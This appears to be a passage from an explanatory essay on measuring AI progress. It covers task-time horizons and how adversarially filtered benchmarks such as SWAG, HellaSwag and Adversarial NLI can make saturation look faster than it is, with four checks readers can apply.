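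The curve is close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 30 minutes are, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Tasks in the flat stretch behave like a benchmark whose items are all about equally hard. A small gain in capability lets a model solve many of them at once, so its horizon jumps. The straight-line estimates were least accurate for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The new curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all twelve measures tried, and most of the improvement came from models in that range.

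Nguyen and Fithian object to reading each stretch of the exponential trend as an equal gain, but they do not challenge the trend itself. When they estimated capability directly and rescaled it to match METR's horizons, the two sets of numbers were almost identical. They also warn that the relationship may bend again for tasks longer than those in the suite. In some other fields, such as understanding video, human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI.

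The time a task takes humans has one clear advantage as a measure of difficulty because it doesn't depend on any model's failures, so builders can use it to choose tasks without selecting for a particular model's weak spots. They would still need to test a range of models to find out whether the tasks are bunched together in difficulty.

### Checks on a claim of fast saturation

Anyone who reads that a benchmark saturated quickly because its release spurred research can check four things.

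The score before filtering shows how much of a benchmark's low starting score comes from the filtering. Filtering SNLI with RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's own score by 30 points, so a later rise on the filtered set would start far below what the model could already do on the full set. If the builders don't report a score on the original pool, the number of rejected questions can give a rough idea, as it does for Humanity's Last Exam. When the score before filtering was high, the later gain may still reflect real progress, since the remaining questions may really be harder, but the low starting score is weak evidence of how models did on the ability as a whole.

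The next step is to find scores for older models that the builders did not use in the filtering. If one of them beats the official starting score, as GPT would have on SWAG, the rise can be measured from that model's score instead. Scores from several older models of different strength can also show how steeply scores rise, unless they are all near zero. The builders can make this comparison fairer from the outset. For a fourth round of Adversarial NLI, Kiela and colleagues had writers try to fool two models with different architectures, so that the items would depend less on the weaknesses of one.

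The announcement date is the least useful of a model's dates, because a model announced after a benchmark came out may or may not have benefited from it. If a model's training ended before the benchmark came out, the release can't have affected its score. For later models, it matters when the developers collected their data and which tests they used to make design choices. A cutoff date for pretraining data isn't enough to rule out an effect, because developers can use newer material in later stages of training or pick the final version by its benchmark scores.

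The last check is to compare progress on the filtered benchmark with progress on an unfiltered test of the same ability, using logits instead of percentage points, as in the comparison of HellaSwag with RACE. A larger gain on the filtered test can come from its slope, the filter model's disadvantage or targeting. Equal gains don't rule out a release effect, because a benchmark that sped up work on an ability would raise scores on both tests. So the comparison also has to cover the years before the release. If scores on the unfiltered test were already rising at the same rate, the new benchmark probably made little difference. If they began rising faster soon after the release, and progress on unrelated abilities did not speed up, there is some support for the claim that the benchmark sped up progress.
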